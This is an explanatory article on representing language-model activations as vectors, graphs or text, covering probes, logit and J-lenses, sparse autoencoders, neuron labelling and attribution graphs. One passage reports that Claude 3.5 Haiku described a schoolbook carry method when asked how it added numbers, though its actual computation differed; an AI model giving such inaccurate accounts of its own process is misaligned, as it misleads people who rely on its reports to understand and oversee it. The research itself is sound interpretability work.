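# Vectors, graphs or words: how to represent what happens inside a language model

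## What an internal state is, and what a format does to it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Most such models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text in a long series of similar steps. Between steps, the results exist only as lists of numbers. Researchers call one of these lists, taken at one step and one place in the text, an activation or an internal state. They study activations because a model's output often shows little about how the model produced it. Nobody can read the raw numbers directly, so researchers represent them as vectors (lists of numbers that one can add, compare and measure), as graphs of parts that act on one another, or as descriptions in ordinary language.

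### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of a language model from input text to next-token probabilities. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists its dimensions.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 128,000. The model has a table with one row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It looks up the row for each token in the prompt, so a twenty-token prompt becomes twenty lists of 4,096 numbers, one per position, and the rest of the computation is arithmetic on those lists.

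Llama 3 8B does its arithmetic in 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has 32 attention heads, and each head works with three short lists of numbers at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value the head copies to the query's position. Later positions get a weight of zero, so information flows only from left to right. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the small model Pythia-70m, adds that only attention can move information between positions.

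The MLP block works on each position separately. It computes 14,336 intermediate values from the 4,096 numbers it receives, then combines them into a new list of 4,096. Each intermediate value is the output of one neuron. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons as typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron takes part in many seemingly unrelated functions.

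Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to the list already at that position:

state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream, an idea that course notes from the Bau Lab credit to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because the stream is a sum, a state late in the model mixes contributions from every earlier block, which is much of why it is hard to read. After layer 32, the model converts the total at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, a step called unembedding, and then converts the scores into probabilities. It uses the last position because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, only that position has access to the whole input. A sampling program picks a token and appends it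 to the text, and the process repeats.

If we count only the residual stream after each layer, the model computes 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers, to generate one new token from a twenty-token prompt. People who refer to "the" internal state of a model usually mean one of those 640 activations.

### What a format makes explicit

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a book on vision, defines a representation as "a formal system for making explicit certain entities or types of information", plus a specification of how the system does it. His example is the number thirty-seven, which can be written as 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals show the number as a sum of powers of ten, and binary shows it as a sum of powers of two. It is therefore easy to see whether a number is a power of ten in Arabic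 numerals but harder to see whether it is a power of two, and the reverse is true in binary. Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. Marr concludes that every representation makes some information explicit at the expense of other information, which it pushes into the background and which may be quite hard to recover.

A format is the kind of object someone uses to represent a state. It determines what a reader can see directly in the representation and what they have to work out.

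*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two ways in which representations can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. Herbert Simon's earlier *On the Forms of Mental Representation* gives an example of representations that are informationally but not computationally equivalent. A vertical line divides a rectangle into two squares, and a diagonal joins opposite corners of the rectangle. To find out whether the diagonal crosses the vertical line inside the rectangle, someone with a list of statements has to prove a theorem, someone with coordinates has to solve a pair of equations, and someone with a drawing only has to look at it.

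How quick and easy an inference is depends on who is making it. Larkin and Simon remark that physics students who lack the rules for reasoning from diagrams find diagrams largely useless. Likewise, a list of 4,096 activations is hopeless for a person to read but ideal for a program that only has to multiply and add, so the best format depends on who or what will use it.

Language models are a fairly extreme case of the distinction. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely lead to different states at the last token. The proof treats the distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with zero volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because the paper gives one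 setting of the weights at which the states differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of landing in the set where the distance is zero, and the paper shows that ordinary training cannot move them into it. The researchers also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that shared a state.

So a prompt and its final state contain the same information for anyone who has the weights, but computing the prompt from the state is much harder than computing the state from the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues can recover the prompt exactly if they have the states at every position. They try vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed state, then do the same at each later position. They offer no efficient method for recovering the prompt from the last state alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes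 the problem as having one correct answer that is hard to compute.

The equivalence also holds in the other direction, which matters more for interpretation. The weights and the prompt completely determine the state, so the state contains no information beyond what they contain. The forward pass makes information explicit, in Marr's sense. A fact that took 32 layers of arithmetic to extract from the prompt may be readable from the state with one multiplication.

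The format in which a machine computes is easy to confuse with the format in which a person reads the result. Marr's engineers had to choose both. General-purpose computers converted decimal input to binary, calculated, and converted back, while most pocket calculators of the time did their arithmetic in decimal throughout. Both displayed 37, so you could not tell from the display which format the machine computed in. A transformer's architecture fixes its computing format as lists of numbers. Whether to translate those lists into a graph or a paragraph is a choice about the display. People need not read vectors just because the model computes with them, and an accurate English sentence about a state does not imply that the model contains anything like a sentence.

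A description can also cover either what a state holds or how the model computed it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel pathways. One estimates the total at about 92, and the other uses something like a memorised addition table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A report that the state holds "95" would be true but would leave out both pathways. If the report added the model's explanation, it would still be right about the content but wrong about the process. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) concede that their method of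 turning activations into text can describe what an activation encodes at one point but cannot at present give the algorithm.

### How much fits in a vector, and how much in a paragraph

It is natural to wonder whether a paragraph is simply too small to hold an activation. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the formula for an upper limit:

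tokens per vector ≤ (numbers in the vector × bits per number) ÷ log₂(vocabulary size)

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes at most about 17 bits, so the vector could in principle encode some 3,860 tokens. A description of 500 tokens has at most about 8,500 bits, so the vector's maximum capacity is nearly eight times as large.

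(The same sum puts a small dent in the injectivity proof, which deals with numbers of unlimited precision. Prompts of 3,863 tokens outnumber the possible 16-bit vectors of this size, so some of them must share a last state. Nikolaou and colleagues do list rounding to fewer bits among the exceptions, and nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish anyway.)

Both ceilings are far too high. The figure for the vector counts every pattern of bits as a separate message, even when two patterns differ only in the last digit of one number, which rarely changes the model's output. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text a model can recover from a vector. They froze Llama-3.1-8B, put a single adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. The longest texts that worked ran to 1,568 tokens. By their measure the vector supplied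 about 4,900 bits, or 7 percent of the ceiling. When they used random words instead of book text, the maximum length fell by half, to 792 tokens, but the number of bits stayed nearly the same. The vector's capacity limits how much unpredictable content a text can contain, and limits its length only as a result.

The figure for the paragraph has the same flaw, since it counts every possible string of 500 tokens and almost none of those are English. Book prose carries roughly 3 bits per token beyond what a good model can predict (4,900 bits divided by 1,568 tokens). By this rough estimate, a readable 500-token description carries around 1,500 bits, well under the 4,900 that a vector can demonstrably deliver.

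This result doesn't show how much information an ordinary activation holds. Kuratov and colleagues optimised vectors at the model's input specifically to pack them with text, whereas a state in the middle of a normal run is a by-product of predicting the next token and may have much less than 4,900 bits of usable information. Even so, a state contains many graded quantities, such as how strongly one candidate word outweighs another. These are awkward to write in English, so a readable description has to leave some out. Using the tokens as a code could avoid this limit, but the text would no longer be readable. This can happen unintentionally. In some early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction of the activation from that text kept improving.

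### The couplet and the five tests

A rhyming couplet is a useful example for comparing formats because it has a single word to look for and an outcome anyone can check. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found components standing for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had output any of the second line. This is evidence that the model had possible rhymes in mind from the start, rather than improvising word by word and finding a rhyme only at the end.

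At that line break, a vector analysis might use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activation as a sum of a few learned features, including one for "rabbit". An attribution graph estimates how much each active feature contributed to the others. Here it would link the sound of "it" to "rabbit", and "rabbit" to the last word of the line. A verbalizer is a language model that takes in the activation and writes about it. It might produce a few sentences about comic verse and a rabbit.

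The example should not stand for all models, or even for all poems. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned in the rest or their tools had missed it. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of open models. Simple classifiers could identify the rhyme from the activations in all three. But when they swapped activations to test whether the output depended on that information, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that models often identify a rhyme early but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead. A state can hold a word that the model never uses, and a description that mentions the word then reports the state's content accurately but wrongly suggests that the model plans to use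 it.

Five tests apply to every format: information kept, readability, faithfulness, use in interventions, and cost.

Information kept is how much of the activation can be recovered from the description. It is usually measured by the fraction of variance explained (FVE). To compute it, one rebuilds the activation from the description, divides the average squared error by the error of always guessing the average activation, and subtracts the result from 1. A perfect rebuild scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The raw vector scores 1 because it is the activation itself, so FVE alone is not enough to judge a format. Readability is how much a person can understand from the description without further computation, and the raw vector fails completely on this measure.

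A description is faithful if its claims are true of the state or the computation, regardless of how well it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the couplet experiment on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and their verbalizer's description mentioned the rabbit. But it also referred to earlier lines of verse that were not in the prompt. A fluent but false claim like this is called a confabulation. This one was easy to catch only because it could be checked against the prompt, and a claim about what the model is planning can't be checked that way.

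That is one reason to care whether a researcher can change the description, carry the change back into the model, and get the predicted output. If someone edits "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, the second line should end differently. If it does, that is evidence that the description captured something the model uses, though the other claims in the description could still be wrong.

The formats differ enormously in the resources needed to build and run their tools. The verbalizer of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues outputs about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a twenty-token couplet at one layer takes about 10,000 tokens. Checking one of those activations for a single known direction takes 4,096 multiplications and a sum in a model as wide as Llama 3 8B.

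## Vectors: directions, features and neurons

Researchers can do a lot with an activation while leaving it as a vector. Most of the useful arithmetic begins with the dot product, which multiplies the activation, entry by entry, by a second list of the same length and adds up the results. The second list is a direction. If researchers have a direction that stands for rabbits, its dot product with an activation measures how strongly the activation represents rabbits.

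In a model whose activations have two numbers instead of 4,096, the "rabbit" direction might be (1, 0). The activation (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 with that direction. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity, here 2 ÷ √5, or about 0.89. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the activation's length, and it runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

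### Finding a direction and testing it

The harder problem is to find a direction that actually represents rabbits. Averaging is an easy way to start. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) record a model's activation just before it answers the request "Tell me about" some concept. They then subtract the average activation for 100 other concepts to remove what the prompts have in common.

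A linear probe gets its direction from labelled examples. Researchers collect activations from texts that have some property and from texts that lack it, then fit a list of weights w and an offset b in the formula

probability of the property = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting pushes the result towards 1 for the first set of texts and towards 0 for the second. If the probe also works on new texts, the property can be read from the activation with one dot product. That doesn't show that the model uses the property, as Ma and Rui found with the coming rhyme.

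Probes can also succeed on networks that have learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing and several other methods produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights. The states of an untrained transformer still depend on the prompt, so a probe can find properties of the text in them. Running the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model is a sensible check.

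Steering uses a direction to change the model's state instead of measuring it. Researchers replace the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and let the forward pass continue. Ablation removes the activation's whole component along v. If adding the "rabbit" direction makes the model write about rabbits, the direction has the effect its name suggests, which no probe can establish. But a large enough α may make a model produce a word even if it would never have used that direction by itself.

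### Reading a state as a list of words

The logit lens needs no training to find its directions, because it takes them from the model's final unembedding step. It applies that step to an activation from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers, to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. The top few tokens roughly describe the state. This works fairly well in late layers and badly in early ones, because the directions that stand for a given word change from layer to layer. The tuned lens is meant to correct for that by fitting a linear map at each layer to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps, which are usually what an investigator wants to see.

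Their own correction, published in July 2026, is the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It starts from a causal question: if someone nudged the activation at layer ℓ very slightly, how would the final-layer activations change, at that position and at every later one? For small nudges the answer is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and over positions:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

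scores = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

W is the model's unembedding matrix, norm is its usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The derivative for a single prompt reflects both how the model is using a concept in that prompt and its general disposition to say the word. Averaging over prompts keeps mostly the disposition. In a model the size of Llama 3 8B, reading one activation takes about 540 million multiplications, nearly all to score the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. That is roughly a fifteenth of the work of running the model on one token.

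Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" at later layers, then "seven". The last few layers showed only the next piece of "crookedly". In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens output just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the "soccer" component of the activations with an equal amount of "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

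Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction. The J-space is the set of points reachable by adding nonnegative multiples of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance of the activations, but it has a disproportionately large influence on what the model reports. The researchers split concept vectors into a part inside the J-space, with a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a part outside it, then repeated the swap with each part at equal strength. The inside part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the outside part.

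The J-lens lists, for each layer and position, single words that the state disposes the model to say, now or later. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. The lens is useful for finding unspoken intermediate results, but a word's absence from the list is poor evidence that the model lacks the information. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that called for a past-tense verb. When they asked for the next word, the model got the tense right, yet "past" never appeared in the lens. It did appear when they asked when the events took place. The model used the information under both questions, but only the second brought the label into the J-space.

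Many concepts also take more than one token to express. When a model has worked out "black hole" on the way to "event horizon", the reading may show only "black", which could equally be the start of "black coffee". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, August 2026) extends the reading to phrases with a method called Concept Lens. The method first takes high-ranking tokens such as "black" and has the model complete each one into a phrase, with the original prompt in view. To get a vector for each phrase, it inserts the phrase into a fixed text that goes on to mention the capital of France, takes the activations on that unrelated sentence, and subtracts the activations normally found there. It then ranks the phrases by how close their vectors are to the original activation, as seen through the J-lens.

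Gong and colleagues tested this on five models with 2,400 prompts, each of which only hinted at an intermediate concept. The right phrase reached the top ten at some middle layer for 36.6 percent of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5 percent with another token-level lens, the R-lens. An earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of concepts reached 21.7 percent. When they added the right phrase to the candidates, the rate rose to between 80 and 99 percent, depending on the model and the lens, so most failures occur because the search for candidates misses the right phrase.

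That search has access to the prompt, so its results need careful interpretation. In one example, the model gave the same answer to two puzzles, and Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly only for the inconsistent one. Someone reading that puzzle could also have come up with the phrase. The only evidence that the phrase describes the model's state is its score, which doesn't depend on how likely the phrase was as a completion.

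### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from the activations alone, without the predefined property that a probe needs or the vocabulary that a lens needs. Researchers build SAEs because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A 4,096-dimensional space can fit only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more at nearly right angles. If only a few features are active at a time, they interfere with one another very little, so a network can tolerate the overlap.

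An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature values f, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximate activation x̂:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in f)

E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when the SAE uses many features. Each column of D is the direction of one feature and has length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by making the values tiny and the directions huge. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to lower the loss over many activations.

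Take the two-number model again and give it three features, one more than it has dimensions. Let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, with every entry of b at −0.05, c at zero and λ at 0.1. For the activation (2, 1), the encoder computes:

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with (2, 1) | Value after offset and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.95 |
| end of a line | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.95 |
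| French text | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2 | 0 |

The decoder adds 1.95 of "rabbit" to 0.95 of "end of a line" and gets (1.95, 0.95). The squared error is 0.005 and the penalty is 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29, so the loss is 0.295. Another mixture, with 2.6 of "rabbit", 1.8 of "end of a line" and 1 of "French text", rebuilds (2, 1) perfectly, but its penalty brings its loss to 0.54. Training therefore favors the description with two features. Without the penalty it would not, and "French text" could appear in the description of an English couplet.

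Now suppose the model is reading about a rabbit in French, with 2 of "rabbit" and 1 of "French text". The activation is (1.4, −0.8). Its dot product with the French direction is only −0.2, because the rabbit direction points partly the opposite way and cancels the French contribution. The encoder therefore outputs 1.35 of "rabbit" and no "French text", and the squared error rises to 0.64. An SAE can miss a feature that is present in this way, although real activations have far more dimensions, so interference this strong should be rarer.

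Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses an SAE that keeps 32 of 32,768 values in a small model, Pythia 160M. Replacing the model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions made its predictions about as poor as those of a version that had seen only 10 percent of the training data. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, had estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually worsened a model's predictions as much as cutting its training compute by 90 percent or more. He also explained that this damage is hard to see in published scores because an SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even most of them, and still raise the prediction error by only a fraction of a unit.

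Méloux and colleagues include SAEs among the methods that give plausible results on random networks, so a dictionary of sensible-looking features is not by itself evidence of anything the model learned. Neuronpedia, a public collection, has SAE dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and other open models.

### From a feature number to a label

For the line break in the couplet, an SAE's output might include "feature 21,044: 1.95". This isn't useful until someone works out what feature 21,044 stands for. Researchers usually collect the texts on which the feature is most active and guess what those texts have in common.

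In 2023, OpenAI automated the guessing for neurons. GPT-4 was given excerpts of text with a neuron's activation on each token, and it wrote a short explanation of the neuron. Then, given only the explanation and a text, it predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. A little over 1,000 explanations, about a third of a percent, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly.

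OpenAI noted that some neurons may have no short description, and that the method's explanations cover only what makes a neuron active, not what the neuron then does. A neuron that is active on full stops could help predict a capital letter or count sentences.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept the same scheme but generated many candidate labels for each neuron and picked the one that scored best. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments containing "ab" scored 0.86. They labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $21,000, or 4.6 cents each. Their labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels written by people. The test is fairly easy, though, because for each neuron it uses the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations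 and only 5 random ones. A label can therefore score well while being wrong about all the moderate activations.

In a much harsher test, Paulo and Belrose had a language model predict the value of every feature from its label and the text, replaced the real values with those predictions, and ran the rest of Pythia 160M on the result. This was hardly better than setting the layer's output to zero, because the predictions included too many false positives. Only 32 of the 32,768 features should be active, so wrongly activating just 1 percent of the others produces over 300 false positives. Predictions from their labels were right about inactive features only around 80 percent of the time. A label such as "animals in verse" may describe a feature correctly but be far too imprecise to replace it.

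By November 2026, the labeller could run its own experiments. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. From a description alone, a judge model could tell passages that strongly activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with simulated ones, they recovered 73 percent of the repairable damage. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These results are much better than those of 2023, but they concern strong activations, one neuron at a time. They don't show that anyone could now pass Paulo and Belrose's test, in which many small mistakes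 add up.

OpenAI's worry about neurons' downstream effects has turned out to be justified. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label, from the work of Choi and colleagues, does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found the pattern by applying the J-lens to the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream.

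### Whether neurons need a dictionary at all

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because individual neurons were hard to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. If this is right, researchers will learn little from studying neurons directly and must first separate the features with a learned dictionary.

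Cammarata, one of the people who made that case, has changed his mind. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, returns to the image-model circuit that introduced the idea, which he and Chris Olah found in 2019. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He now argues that nothing later in the network reads that combination, so the network was not storing a car there. He also retrained the image model with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data. He found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

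Cammarata thinks neurons in language models look messy because they grow offshoots during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The texts that activate it look arbitrary unless one knows this history. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main function and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single function.

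Tigges and colleagues ran the controlled tests on a model that routes each token among alternative MLP blocks, called experts. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations on each forward pass, the prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also traced what drives each neuron and what its output affects. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that far outweighed the rest.

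Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, which matters for the graphs that researchers build from these units. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can therefore mean different things in different contexts and still be readable in each.

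The replies came within weeks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the Goodfire results were based on and requested the same tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. This is a fair request, since people want interpretability mostly for situations nobody anticipated.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. The allowed rise in error stayed at 2.9 percent, and the question was how many neurons each model had to keep. Within the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's test had also left alone the shared expert, a block that processes every token. With that block included,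 the same rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. None of this shows that individual neurons are unreadable. It does show that a complete account of one token would mean reading a great many of them, and that the number grows with the model.

The two camps may partly be talking about different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise and it is needed much more in the stream. The dimensions of Llama 3 8B make this plausible. Its 458,752 neurons all write into a stream of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons per number, so their contributions have to overlap. Even if Goodfire is entirely right about neurons, someone who has only a residual-stream activation can't simply read off which neurons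 produced it, and still needs probes, lenses or a dictionary. Someone who can record the MLP blocks as the model runs may well do better to start with the neurons.

### When one direction is not enough

For a property specified in advance, few representations work better than a direction. Checking a direction at every token takes almost no compute, and the measurement involves no interpretation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their descriptions and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. An investigator with labelled examples should probably train a probe, but a neuron can work surprisingly well when there are none.

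All of these methods assume that information lies along directions, but it may not. Suppose that in the two-number model some property holds when both numbers have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and fails when the signs differ, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If a probe has offset b, its scores before squashing add up to 2b for each pair, whatever its weights. It therefore cannot score both members of the first pair above both members of the second, even though the pattern is simple.

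It is an open question how much of a language model's information is like this. Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that a substantial part is. He proposes that a network encodes the identity of features and the way they combine in two separate spaces within the same activations, and that SAEs fail to eliminate polysemanticity because they assume a plain sum. If that is right, a larger dictionary of the same kind would not solve the problem.

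## Graphs: recording which parts acted on which

A feature or neuron can show that "rabbit" is active at the line break of the couplet, but not what made it active or what it affected. Researchers use graphs to record these causes and effects. The nodes are parts of the model at particular token positions, so the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes. A directed edge from A to B is a claim that, on this run, A's activity directly changed B's by a stated amount. Edges never run from a later layer or token position to an earlier one, so the graph has no loops. A circuit is a small part of the graph that accounts for some behaviour.

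The edges in such a graph record effects inside the model, whereas the edges in a knowledge graph state facts about the world. The two are easy to confuse because "Dallas → Texas → Austin" could be either. In a knowledge graph, the arrows mean that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, which is true regardless of what any model computes. Lindsey and colleagues found the same chain inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". There, the arrows mean that features for Dallas raised the activity of features for Texas, which raised the score of "Austin". The researchers also found shortcut edges directly from Dallas to Austin, which a knowledge graph of these facts would not include.

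A graph of one run is also less general than a program. "Find the quotation mark that opened the string and output the same kind" is a program for closing a string in Python, and anyone can apply it to a new string. A graph of a model closing one string shows only which parts acted in that run, not whether they follow the same rule on other strings.

### Activation patching

The basic causal test is activation patching. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see what changes. For example, the prompts might be "The parents" and "The parent". After the plural, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If copying one neuron's value from the singular run into the plural run narrows that gap, the model was using the neuron to track whether the subject is plural. To test an edge from A to B, researchers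 patch A and measure B. To test whether the effect is direct, they also hold the other routes from A to B at their original values, which is called path patching.

Ma and Rui used both methods on Gemma-3-27B, the only model they tested that relies on the line break for its rhyme. The rhyme word at the end of the first line determines the rhyme until about layer 30, and the line break determines it after that. Five attention heads account for about 90 percent of the transfer from the rhyme word to the line break. In the other models, the rhyme word determines the rhyme throughout.

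Every patch needs its own forward pass. Patching each neuron of Llama 3 8B once at every position of a twenty-token prompt would take over nine million runs, and testing edges would take more. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each activation changed very slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the neurons. The estimate can be wrong for large changes, so researchers still use patching to check it.

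### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used to make the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method first replaces the MLP blocks with a transcoder, because their neurons are hard to interpret and their nonlinear arithmetic makes it hard to tell how much each input contributes to an output. A transcoder works like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), except that it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input.

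Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The researchers replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident.

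Half is too low for studying a particular answer, so they make corrections for each prompt. They record the attention patterns, meaning how much each head copies from each position, and the divisors that the model uses to rescale its activations, and hold both fixed. Then they add back the transcoder's errors at every layer and position. The result reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only because they built it to, and it may still compute that output in a different way.

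With those parts frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and the formula for an edge is short:

edge from s to t = activation of s × effective weight from s to t

The effective weight is the dot product of the direction that t reads and the vector that s adds to the residual stream, after that vector has passed through every frozen attention head and every layer between s and t.

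This example uses invented numbers for the couplet and a model whose activation vectors have only two entries. A rhyme feature on the word "it" has an activation of 3 and writes (1.6, 0.2) per unit of activation. An attention head copies half of that to the line break, so (0.8, 0.1) arrives. The "rabbit" feature there reads the direction (0.5, 1), so the effective weight is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, and the edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Suppose the word "carrot" contributes another 0.1 and the transcoder's errors contribute 0.4. The incoming edges always add up to the feature's value before thresholding, which here is 1.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 2. If the threshold is 1, the "rabbit" feature is active with a value of 2.

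Deleting the rhyme feature lowers the sum to 0.5, which is below the threshold, so "rabbit" drops to 0. The edge of 1.5 therefore measures the feature's contribution but doesn't directly predict the effect of deleting the feature.

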